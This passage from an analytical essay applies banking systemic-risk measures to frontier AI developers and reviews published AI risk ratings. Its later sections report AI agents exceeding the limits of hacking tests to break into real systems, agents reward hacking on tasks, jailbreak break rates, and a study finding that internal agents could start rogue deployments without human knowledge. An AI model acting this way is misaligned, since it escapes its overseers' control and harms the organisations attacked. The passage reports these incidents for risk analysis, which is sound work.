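The two firms are almost equally vulnerable to a crisis, but the bank's distress is associated with a rise in system risk more than two and a half times as large as the other firm's. A supervisor who used the right-hand column to decide which firm was more dangerous would see almost no difference.

Neither direction establishes cause, because a bank and the system may both be losing money as a result of the same recession. Adrian and Brunnermeier warn regulators against using ΔCoVaR as a target or as the basis for a tax, and the warning also applies to the forward-looking version they built to show risk accumulating in calm periods. The figures also do not add up to a total. If a large bank split into ten identical smaller copies, each would have the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original.

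Marginal expected shortfall, or MES, which Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed, starts from distress in the system. It is a firm's average loss on the market's worst 5% of days:

MESᵢ = −E(Rᵢ | Rₛ < Q)

where Rᵢ is the firm's return, Rₛ is the market's return and Q is the level that the market falls below on 5% of days. MES also equals the rate at which the system's expected loss on those days changes as the firm becomes a larger part of it.

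If the system consists only of these firms, their MES figures, each multiplied by the firm's share of the system, add up to the system's expected loss on bad days. Suppose one bank makes up 60% of the system and loses 4% on bad days, and another makes up 40% and loses 2%. The system loses 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.2%, and the first bank accounts for three quarters of that. This is the bank's share of the losses in a crisis, though it may have done little to start the crisis. In Löffler and Raupach's normal model, MES and exposure ΔCoVaR are nearly interchangeable.

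SRISK, developed by Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle among others, estimates how much capital a firm would be short of if the market were under severe stress. Let D be the firm's debt, W the market value of its equity, L the fraction of that equity it would lose and k the ratio of equity to assets that it needs. Then

SRISK = k × [D + (1 − L)W] − (1 − L)W

The first term is the equity the firm would need after the shock, and the second is the equity it would have left. A bank with $920 billion of debt and $80 billion of equity that loses half its equity would have $40 billion left. At a required ratio of 8% it would need $76.8 billion, so its SRISK is $36.8 billion. Analysts need the firm's balance sheet as well as its share price to calculate SRISK. Like MES, SRISK measures how a firm fares in a crisis that has already begun.

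### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, applied his method to banks. The members join one at a time, and each is charged with the risk it adds on arrival. What a member adds depends on who is already there, so the method averages over every possible order. For developers A, B and C there are six:

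| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.5** | **2.0** | **1.5** |

Every row adds up to 6, so the averages do too. Scoring each developer alone or by removal gives totals that don't equal 6. The Shapley value also ranks the developers differently from either rule, with A first, B second and C third.

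For a group of n members, the general formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum covers every group S that includes developer i, s is the number of members in S, and v is the risk the group creates. With three developers, the weights are 1/3 for the case in which the developer is alone, 1/6 for each case in which it joins one rival, and 1/3 for the case in which it joins both. For A, the sum is 3/3 + 1/6 + 4/6 + 2/3 = 2.5.

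Working from the scenarios gives the same answer more quickly. Each developer bears its own loss-of-control risk in full. A and B split the 2 points for the pathogen equally, and A and C split the 1 point for the race equally. A therefore has 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 points, B has 1 + 1 = 2 and C has 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The extra risk that two members create by being present together falls equally on both, which Tarashev and colleagues call the fairness property.

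Shapley values are also identical for two developers that play identical roles, and zero for a developer that adds no risk to any group. If an authority is unsure which of several risk models is right, it can average them, weighting each by how much it trusts that model. The Shapley values of the combined model are then the same weighted average of the separate models' values.

Tarashev and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a bank's contribution grows faster than its size. In one of their examples, banks about five times as large as the others contribute about 18 times as much, because large banks take part in more of the extreme losses. This may not carry over to AI, where one small developer's system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

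### "If we stop, others will do it"

Developers sometimes defend dangerous work by arguing that a rival would do it anyway. In the invented case, B could correctly say that if it shut down, the terrorist would use A's model instead. B's shutdown would reduce the risk only from 6% to 5%, so its removal effect is a sixth of the total risk, although its Shapley value is a third.

But A can say the same about B. If both accept the argument, both carry on and the risk stays at 6%. If both stopped, it would fall to 1%. The separate removal effects of A and B account for only 3 of those 5 points. The other 2 are the pathogen risk, which disappears only if both stop. A developer's removal effect measures what it can change while the others carry on, so a small effect doesn't show that the developer has a small share of the responsibility.

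Banks can show the same pattern. In a model by Tarashev and colleagues with four banks of equal size, removing one bank lowers the measure of system risk from 18.4 to 17.6 cents per dollar, a fall of about 4%, but that bank's Shapley value is 20% of the total. It is the most likely to fail, but it tends to fail on its own, so it adds little risk to the full group and much more to smaller groups.

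Even where the argument is sound, it usually covers only part of a developer's risk. If B stopped, its own loss-of-control risk would end, and A couldn't replace that risk. Stopping can also change how rivals behave. If C stopped, its race with A would end, so the risk would fall by 2 points even though C alone creates only 1.

The argument also weakens as other developers stop. While B is still developing, A's departure would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. Once B has stopped, A's departure would reduce it by 4, from 5% to 1%. These figures make stopping alone look pointless, but they also make an agreement valuable, so a developer that is willing to stop if its rivals do has a reason to seek one.

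The strongest version of the argument relies on relative safety. Suppose B is more careful than its rivals, and that if it left, its customers and researchers would move to A and C and raise the risk from those two to 6.5%. B's departure would then raise the total by half a point, so B would do less harm by continuing than by stopping. Its Shapley value is still 1.5 points, a quarter of the total, because it adds risk in most of the orders in which developers could join. B could therefore be right to continue and still owe a quarter of the cost of insurance or safety research.

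This version depends on what the rivals would do in B's absence, which nobody can observe. Every developer also has a commercial reason to believe that it is safer than its rivals, which can't be true of both A and B. A regulator should ask for evidence on specific questions, such as whether a rival already has an equivalent model, how long it would take to build one, and whether its safeguards are weaker. If a rival would need a year to catch up, stopping would at least delay the risk by a year.

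### Choosing a rule for blame, liability and restraint

Tarashev and colleagues distinguish a bank's contribution to the system's risk from its expected part in a crisis. They recommend using its contribution for rules meant to limit risk and its expected part in a crisis for setting fair insurance premiums.

A bank's share of the insurance premiums and its share by Shapley value can differ greatly. In one of their examples, five small banks each make up 7% of the system and five large banks each make up 13%. System risk is the 99.9% VaR, which equals the loss when two large banks fail. The small banks play no part in that loss, so their fair premium for insurance against it is zero. Yet the total risk would halve without them, and their combined Shapley value is 34%. If the correlation between the banks is somewhat higher, the 99.9% loss becomes the failure of four small banks. The small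 banks' share of the premiums then rises from 0% to 100%, while their share by Shapley value falls to 28%.

For the AI developers, suppose that B's model is cheaper and that the terrorist would choose it three times out of four. B would then account for 1.5 of the 2 points for the pathogen and A for 0.5. With the race split equally, the four rules give:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
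| Risk if alone | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Fall in risk if removed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Expected part in a catastrophe | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

An insurer and a regulator would both be right to rank B differently, because they are making different decisions. An insurer that covered the cost of catastrophes would charge B the most, because B's model is the most likely to be involved. A regulator that could shut down only one developer would reduce the risk least by choosing B.

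The removal effect is the right measure for deciding whether to stop one developer while the others continue, but it can mislead a regulator that can stop two. A and C have the largest removal effects, yet stopping both would leave a 3% risk from B, while stopping A and B would leave a risk of only 1%. The regulator should compare the risks of the groups that would remain rather than add up scores for individual developers.

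The Shapley value is even less suitable for this purpose, because it is the same whether two developers are substitutes or both essential, and a regulator needs to know which is true. If the terrorist needed both A's model and B's to make the pathogen, stopping either one would remove the whole 2 points, but the Shapley value would still split those points equally between A and B.

Contributions are more useful for setting requirements across a whole sector. Tarashev and colleagues found that when banks differ only in how strongly shared shocks affect them, rules that equalise their contributions reach a given level of safety with less capital than rules that equalise the banks' individual riskiness.

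**Liability.** After a catastrophe, investigators may know whose model was involved, and compensation can be based on that. A strict test of whether the harm would have happened anyway is a problem in the pathogen scenario, because A and B could each escape liability by arguing that the other would have caused the harm. Before a catastrophe, insurers can reasonably base premiums on expected involvement, but this doesn't account for how developers affect their rivals. C would pay nothing for provoking A into skipping tests if investigators found that only A's system was involved.

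The Shapley value is a fair starting point for assigning blame when there is no other reason to treat the parties differently. It ignores intent, negligence and what each developer knew. If A ignored clear warnings during the race and C had no way of knowing about them, few people would blame the two equally, but the Shapley value would still split that point equally between them. The score for a developer alone is useful for judging its own precautions, because the developer can't excuse that score by saying others were just as dangerous.

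### How large the errors are in finance

The formulas for banks rely on analysts being able to estimate their inputs well. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, tested this for MES and CoVaR using daily returns from 1974 to 2012 for the 200 largest American financial firms. They set up a best case, in which both measures were conceptually perfect and limited data was the only source of error. On average, MES could identify 39% of the riskiest banks beyond reasonable doubt, and CoVaR could identify 6%.

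To judge whether that was good enough, they compared two policies. A blanket policy makes every bank hold extra capital. A targeted policy applies only to the banks that the measure identifies, so it is cheaper but misses some dangerous ones. Let χ be the expected yearly cost of crises if nobody acts, κ the yearly cost of the blanket policy, ψ the share of banks that are risky and φ the share of those that the measure catches. The costs are

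blanket policy = κ

targeted policy = (1 − φ)χ + φψκ

The targeted policy is better when φ is at least (χ − κ)/(χ − ψκ). Danielsson and colleagues used estimates of 2.64% of national output for χ and 0.72% for κ, and assumed that 10% of banks were risky (ψ). With these values, the measure has to identify about 75% of the risky banks (φ). If capital were 50% more expensive, it would still have to identify 62%.

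For AI, the formula implies an even higher standard. If the expected yearly cost of a catastrophe were 100 times the cost of precautions for every developer, a targeted policy would have to catch over 99% of the dangerous developers. This assumes that blanket precautions would work, which nobody has established for AI, and the argument would fail if they cost nearly as much as the harm they prevented. But where effective precautions are cheap compared with the possible loss, a government should apply them to every developer without waiting for a reliable division of the risk.

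Results also depend on the choice of measure and method. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* finds that different measures identify different American institutions as systemically important. Its rankings closely resemble those from sorting firms by market risk or liabilities, which supports the simple indicator scores that bank supervisors use. In *How reliable are systemic risk measures?*, Pasieczna-Dixit (2025) found that estimates of MES and ΔCoVaR for major European banks had a spread of more than 65% of their average value.

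Löffler and Raupach show that, even with perfect data, a bank can make the system riskier and reduce its own measured contribution. ΔCoVaR depends on the correlation between the bank and the system, and a bank can lower that correlation by taking large risks that other banks don't share. In one example, a bank raises the volatility from such risks from 15% to 25% a year. The system becomes riskier, but the bank's ΔCoVaR falls by 30.4%. MES doesn't have this fault, but it and the other measures can mislead if one bank dominates the system. When that bank takes on more of the risk that all banks share, its competitors' measured contributions may rise faster than its own. If the supervisor charged banks by measured contribution, the dominant bank could gain an advantage over its competitors by becoming riskier.

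Contagion is also hard to measure. ΔCoVaR tends to give a low score to a bank whose losses spread to others. An equivalent mistake in AI would be to give a low score to a developer whose stolen model enabled attacks through other companies' systems.

Some of the evidence is favorable. *Backtesting Marginal Expected Shortfall and Related Systemic Risk Measures* finds that one standard model gives valid medium-term forecasts of MES and SRISK. *The Estimation Risk in Extreme Systemic Risk Forecasts* (Hoga, 2023) provides a way to put intervals around MES forecasts to show their uncertainty. These intervals are useful because a forecast can be right on average but too imprecise to show which of two banks is riskier.

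### What AI lacks

ΔCoVaR, MES and SRISK all need market prices, which are a poor guide to catastrophic risk from AI. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own, and the share price of its parent, Alphabet, also depends on advertising and cloud computing. Even if a company only develops frontier AI, its share price reflects what investors expect to gain or lose, and they can't lose more than they invested, however many people a catastrophe kills. A dangerous new capability might even raise the price if customers would pay for it.

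Frontier AI also has no history of catastrophic losses. Extreme losses are rare even in banking, so analysts often have to extrapolate from moderate ones. *Robustness and informativeness of systemic risk measures* (Löffler and Raupach, 2013) shows that the resulting estimates can look reassuring when the true risk is high. Löffler and Raupach doubt that measures based on market prices can do much to identify systemically important banks or set their capital requirements.

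The Shapley value doesn't require prices, only a risk figure for every possible group of developers, but those figures are hard to obtain. Tarashev and colleagues could calculate such figures for banks from each bank's size, its probability of default, the share of its debts it would fail to repay and its sensitivity to shared shocks. They also assumed that a bank's losses don't depend on which other banks exist. They acknowledge that this ignores lending between banks, through which one failure can cause another. The assumption would be much less realistic for AI developers, because the risk from developers A and C without developer B depends on how A and C would respond to B's absence.

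The number of possible groups also grows quickly. Three developers can form 7 groups, five can form 31 and ten can form 1,023. Only one group can be observed at a time, so nearly all of the risk estimates for these groups have to come from judgement.

### Estimating the risk from scenarios

Insurers already put figures on disasters that have never happened. In 2024 the US government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, with a stated street corner, amount of radioactive caesium, wind speed and wind direction. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar process for frontier AI:

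1. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might stop them.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures.
4. The groups repeat the process, and each learns from the other's work.

Keeping the writers and underwriters independent reduces the risk that the underwriters will think a story likely just because it is vivid. Detail can also lead them to take seriously a danger they had overlooked, or show them how many unlikely steps a frightening story requires.

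Carpenter and colleagues describe the losses with a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, and X(t) is the total loss. If a scenario happens on average once in 50 years and causes $500 billion of damage each time, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The probability of at least one event in a given year is 1 − e^(−1/50), or just under 2%, about the same as the pathogen risk in the invented case.

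Carpenter and colleagues don't divide the risk among developers, but an analyst could extend their process to do so. For each scenario, the underwriters would also say which developers' models or actions it requires, and how its probability would change if some of those developers were absent. The analyst could then calculate the risk for every group of developers, as with the pathogen, loss-of-control and race scenarios. This takes far fewer judgements than asking experts for 1,023 separate figures, and others can see which assumption each result depends on. The detailed stories are essential because only an account of how the pathogen was made can show whether A's model could have replaced B's.

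### How uncertain the shares would be

In medicine or climate policy, analysts mostly know what can go wrong and have to estimate how often. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with frontier AI, analysts can't even list the events to which they would assign probabilities. Repeated attempts to list them can uncover some catastrophes that no one had imagined, but can't show how many are still missing.

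Developers' shares of the risk can be more reliable than the total. If the underwriters overestimate the probability of every scenario by a factor of three, the total risk is three times too high but each developer's share is still correct. An error in a single scenario, however, can change the shares. The table shows the effect of varying only the pathogen risk in the invented case, by a factor of four in each direction. The figures for A, B and C are their Shapley values in percentage points.

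| Pathogen risk | Total risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 5.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

A has the largest share in every row, between 39% and 46%, so a regulator could have some confidence in this despite the large disagreement about the pathogen. B and C swap ranks, and C's share falls from a third to an eighth even though its contribution in points stays the same. A rule that set C's obligations by its share would therefore depend heavily on an estimate of other companies' risks.

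Missing scenarios could distort the results more than wrong probabilities. Suppose the analysis omits a scenario in which C's system alone causes a catastrophe, with a true risk of 3 points a year. C's true contribution would be 4.5 points out of 9, half the total, and C would move from last in the ranking to first. Varying the probabilities of the known scenarios would not reveal this mistake.

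## Scoring developers with the data that exist

Bank supervisors set capital requirements every year without solving these problems. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules for banks, scores the largest banks on figures from their own accounts, so nobody has to estimate how the system would behave without a particular bank. No regulator scores AI developers this way, but several organisations publish ratings of developers' models or conduct.

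### The Basel score for global banks

The Committee uses 13 indicators in five categories. For each indicator,

points = 10,000 × bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample

For example, a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures gets 300 points for size. Each category score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the five category scores. The last column shows an invented bank.

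| Category | What the bank reports | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including loans | 300 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside its home country | 400 |
| Interconnection | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | 250 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody of clients' assets, underwriting, trading | 500 (1,000 before the cap) |
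| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities for trading or sale | 350 |
| **Average** | | **360** |

A bank with 130 points or more counts as globally important and needs extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises in steps of 100 points, and a bank with 360 points needs an extra 2%. The Committee caps substitutability at 500 points because a few banks dominate payments and custody. Without the cap, the invented bank would score 460 and need an extra 2.5%.

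The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, and leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. It is also purely relative, so no score would change if every bank doubled in size and complexity.

Some evidence suggests that simple indicators can replace the difficult formulas. Mathias Drehmann and Nikola Tarashev of the BIS found in 2011 that a bank's size and its lending to and borrowing from other banks were good approximations to model-based measures of its importance. A later comparison also found that model-based rankings closely resembled simple ones. But agreement between two measures doesn't prove that either predicts crises. Analysts can apply the Basel method to AI developers, but this evidence doesn't support that use, because there is no trusted model-based measure for AI developers to compare the simple indicators with.

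### Concordia AI's risk index

Existing ratings of AI developers measure hazard and conduct. Hazard scores rate what a developer's systems can do and how well their safeguards hold. Conduct scores rate how carefully the company behaves, for instance whether it lets outsiders test its models. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other, since even a careful company can build a very dangerous model.

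Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation which publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, also produces a hazard score on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform assesses models from 15 developers across four fields: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score from tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score from tests of behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards) and answering honestly. A risk index combines the two, and is highest for models that score high on capability and low on safety.

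The simplest index with this property would be

risk = capability × (1 − safety/100)

Suppose one model scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, and another scores 50 and 60. Their risk scores are 8 and 20, so the stronger model looks much less dangerous. This is reasonable if its safeguards work in practice. If an attacker bypasses them, or the developer runs the model without them, the models should be compared on capability, 80 against 50, and the stronger one looks more dangerous.

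Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked the highest risk index that any model had reached so far. Over the previous year, it rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Because these are running maximums, they can't fall even if every later model is safer. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

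The risk index for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in all four fields. The index for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while the index for xAI's Grok climbed sharply in loss of control. GPT and Claude were also the only model families that consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreak methods.

In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Because the rise coincided with a new version, it may reflect changes in the method as well as in the models.

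### Gray Swan's hazard tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for individual models instead of a combined score. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The chemical and biological tests measure how often a single attempt to break the safeguards succeeds. A third test measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

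| Model, November 2026 | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

How much these differences matter depends on how many times an attacker tries. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten biological attacks would have a 25% chance of getting through Astra's safeguards at least once, and a 47% chance of getting through Neon's. After 100 attempts, the chances would be 95% and nearly 100%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and developers can ban attackers, but a low break rate still offers much less protection against someone who keeps trying than against someone who tries only a few times.

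Small rates also matter when a developer runs many agents at once. At Astra's reward-hacking rate, about ten of 1,200 agents working on tasks like Gray Swan's would cheat.

Gray Swan also runs public contests to find new attacks. In the one that began on 16 November 2026, about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Creative contestants may find safeguard weaknesses that a fixed set of questions misses.

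A break rate doesn't measure how useful the model's answer would be to someone making a weapon. To get a probability of harm from Gray Swan's rates, an analyst would also need to estimate how many people would try to make one and how much the model would help them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends better probabilistic measures and a clearer account of what each test can and can't measure.

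A developer's score also depends on how its models' results are combined. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. Google DeepMind's score from these two models would be 13.3% by a simple average, 18.6% if only the worst model counted, and 9.1% by an average weighted by use if Neon handled 90% of tasks. The worst model's result is the safest basis for scoring the risk of a catastrophe that a single model could cause. An average weighted by use suits harms that grow with the number of tasks.

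### The AI Safety Index

The best-known score of developers' conduct is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The grades depend partly on how a company tests its models, what its safety framework requires, how it protects whistleblowers and how much it discloses.

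The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Letter grades run from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F in one-point steps, and a plus or minus changes the score by about a third of a point.

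Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C since the winter edition, though another 0.02 points would have kept it at C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Companies scored lowest on planning for existential risk, where six failed and none did better than a D+.

The overall grade covers matters such as privacy and watermarks as well as catastrophic risk. The domains of risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety relate more closely to catastrophic risk. Averaging only their published letter grades gives Anthropic 2.1, OpenAI 2.0 and Google DeepMind 1.8. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 points to about 0.13, and xAI moves from seventh place to fifth.

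Companies get credit on some indicators for their positions as well as their precautions. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence, and another is whether it completed the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The independent panel limits the institute's influence over the grades, but the institute still chose the indicators. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

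The *Systemic Risk Monitor for Frontier AI Labs* mostly measures a company's vulnerability, rather than hazard or conduct. It gives each company a fragility score from 0 to 10, adding a point for events such as the departure of a chief executive or a dispute on the board. Safety incidents can also add a point. Evidence expires after 180 days unless a new event confirms it, so a point for the July attack on Hugging Face would disappear in January 2027 even if OpenAI had fixed nothing.

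### Estimates of compute and usage

In a Basel-style score for AI, compute and usage would be the natural measures of a developer's size. Analysts can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

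Most leading developers no longer publish their compute figures, so analysts have to estimate them from chip purchases, data centres and running times. Errors in these estimates affect every developer's calculated share of the industry's compute. Suppose an analyst estimates one developer's compute at 2 units and the rest of the industry's at 8, a share of 20%. If the estimate of 2 units could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the developer's true share could be anywhere from 8% to 43%.

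A developer's share of usage depends on whether it is measured by spending or by users. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Among the general public, OpenAI was far ahead of Anthropic, and had announced in October that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Companies' spending probably better indicates how much autonomous work a developer's agents do, while the number of users is more relevant to mass manipulation. Neither measure includes the AI that developers run inside their own companies.

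Compute and usage are most useful for estimating how far a failure could spread, which the Basel score also measures for banks. They provide no information about a developer's safeguards.

### The rankings side by side

The table shows the hazard and conduct ratings side by side. The second column of grades gives the average for the three domains closest to catastrophic risk. A dash under Concordia means that Concordia singled out no trend for that developer in its main findings for late 2025. The last column shows how often attackers broke the biological safeguards of the newest flagship models in Gray Swan's reports of 17 and 18 November 2026, which covered only OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

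| Developer | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, three domains | Concordia, late 2025 | Gray Swan, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.1 | Stable and low | |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.0 | Stable and low | 2.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.8 | – | 6.2% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.0 | – | |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.2 | – | |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell in three fields | |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.6 | Rose sharply in loss of control | |
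| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.0 | Rose, then fell in three fields | |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.0 | – | |

Anthropic and OpenAI do well on both kinds of score. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Safety Index includes models' results on safety benchmarks, and a company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests will score higher on both.

DeepSeek shows how the two kinds of score can diverge. It failed on conduct largely because it has published no safety framework, yet its hazard had been falling in three of Concordia's four fields. The lack of a framework doesn't make a model more dangerous today, but it leaves outsiders with little idea of what DeepSeek would do if its next model were much more capable.

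A developer's overall rank in the Safety Index can also differ from its rank in a single domain. Meta is fourth overall, but it received a D− for current harms, below the C− of both Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta does better on paperwork and testing procedures than on the harms of its current products. A single ranking hides this difference, which a regulator might respond to in quite different ways.

### Low scores before serious incidents

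Less than a year after Concordia rated GPT and Claude stable and low in risk, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* similarly reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the centre's own risk index, and called it the safest frontier model at the time.

The ratings were partly out of date because they covered models from 2025, while the incidents involved newer and more capable ones, some of them unreleased. Concordia warned about loss of control on 29 May, after Anthropic's first breaches but about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It announced a severalfold rise a month after the attack.

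More frequent updates wouldn't have solved the larger problem, which is that the index measured refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. These show how a model responds to a person who wants to misuse it. In 2026 the agents' own developers had set them to work on hacking tests, and the agents went beyond the limits of those tests without any criminal persuading them to attack anyone. A high score for refusing harmful requests would have lowered the developers' risk index without making the test environment any more secure.

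The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). The summer edition of the Safety Index had a different gap, because its evidence ended on 3 June, before anyone outside the companies knew of the breaches. Anthropic's top grade therefore didn't account for them.

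Concordia's ranking of the developers may still be right. OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most capable agents in the world, and they disclosed incidents that other companies might have kept quiet. A developer with weaker agents, or fewer of them, could have worse safeguards and still have no known break-ins. To compare developers fairly, an analyst would need the number of incidents per agent or per test, which no company publishes.

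METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. METR could reach this conclusion because it had seen how the companies used and monitored their models. A rogue deployment isn't what happened at Hugging Face, but it resembles that incident much more than a jailbreak does.

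Concordia's 2025 index may therefore have been a fair guide to which public models were easiest to misuse, but it was a poor one to which developers were most likely to lose control of an agent. A low score on the next edition would be weak evidence about loss of control unless the tests cover agents on long tasks, with the permissions and safeguards their developers actually give them.

### Tiers in the law

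Some laws already sort models or developers by indicators like these. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold, after considering:

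- its number of parameters, training data and training compute;
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images;
- its results on tests of capability;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- its number of registered end users.

This resembles the Basel list, but the Act assigns no weights and has only one upper tier, so the same basic duties apply to a model just over the compute threshold and to one with a hundred times the compute.

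California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a large frontier developer, with stricter duties, if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a revenue test.

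Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of hazard because investors can pay for an enormous training run long before the company has customers. A start-up that spent $2 billion on compute and earned $50 million would be exempt from California's stricter duties, regardless of what its model could do.

Compute is more closely tied to capability, but the link weakens over time. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a developer could use the EU's threshold amount of compute to match a model trained at California's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Fixed thresholds are still useful for deciding who must report, because a developer can check whether a model will exceed them before training it, while a score based on test results isn't available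 until afterwards.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. After release, the developer can't withdraw it, ban a user or repair a safeguard on other people's copies. Users can also train the safeguards away, often at very low cost, so the original model's break rate hardly matters for an attacker willing to do this. When the earlier formula is used to score risk from a determined attacker, it should set an open-weight model's safety close to zero. This would raise the risk of the model with a capability of 80 from 8 to nearly 80.

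Concordia's 2025 report found that open-weight and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed. An open-weight model can still pose more risk than a closed model with a similar safety score, because users can remove safeguards only from the open one. On the other hand, outside researchers can examine an open model without permission, and a weak open model may add almost nothing to what people could already do.

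Usage is also harder to count, because the developer can't see most copies. It is also unclear who should be scored for a modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a new provider if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less, so someone who makes a model dangerous this way usually wouldn't count as a new provider. The original developer's score should include modifications it could easily have foreseen.

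A ranking of frontier developers, which build general-purpose models, could leave out the makers of specialised biological tools, such as those that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on an index that placed 13 of 57 such tools in its highest category of concern.

### Missing disclosure

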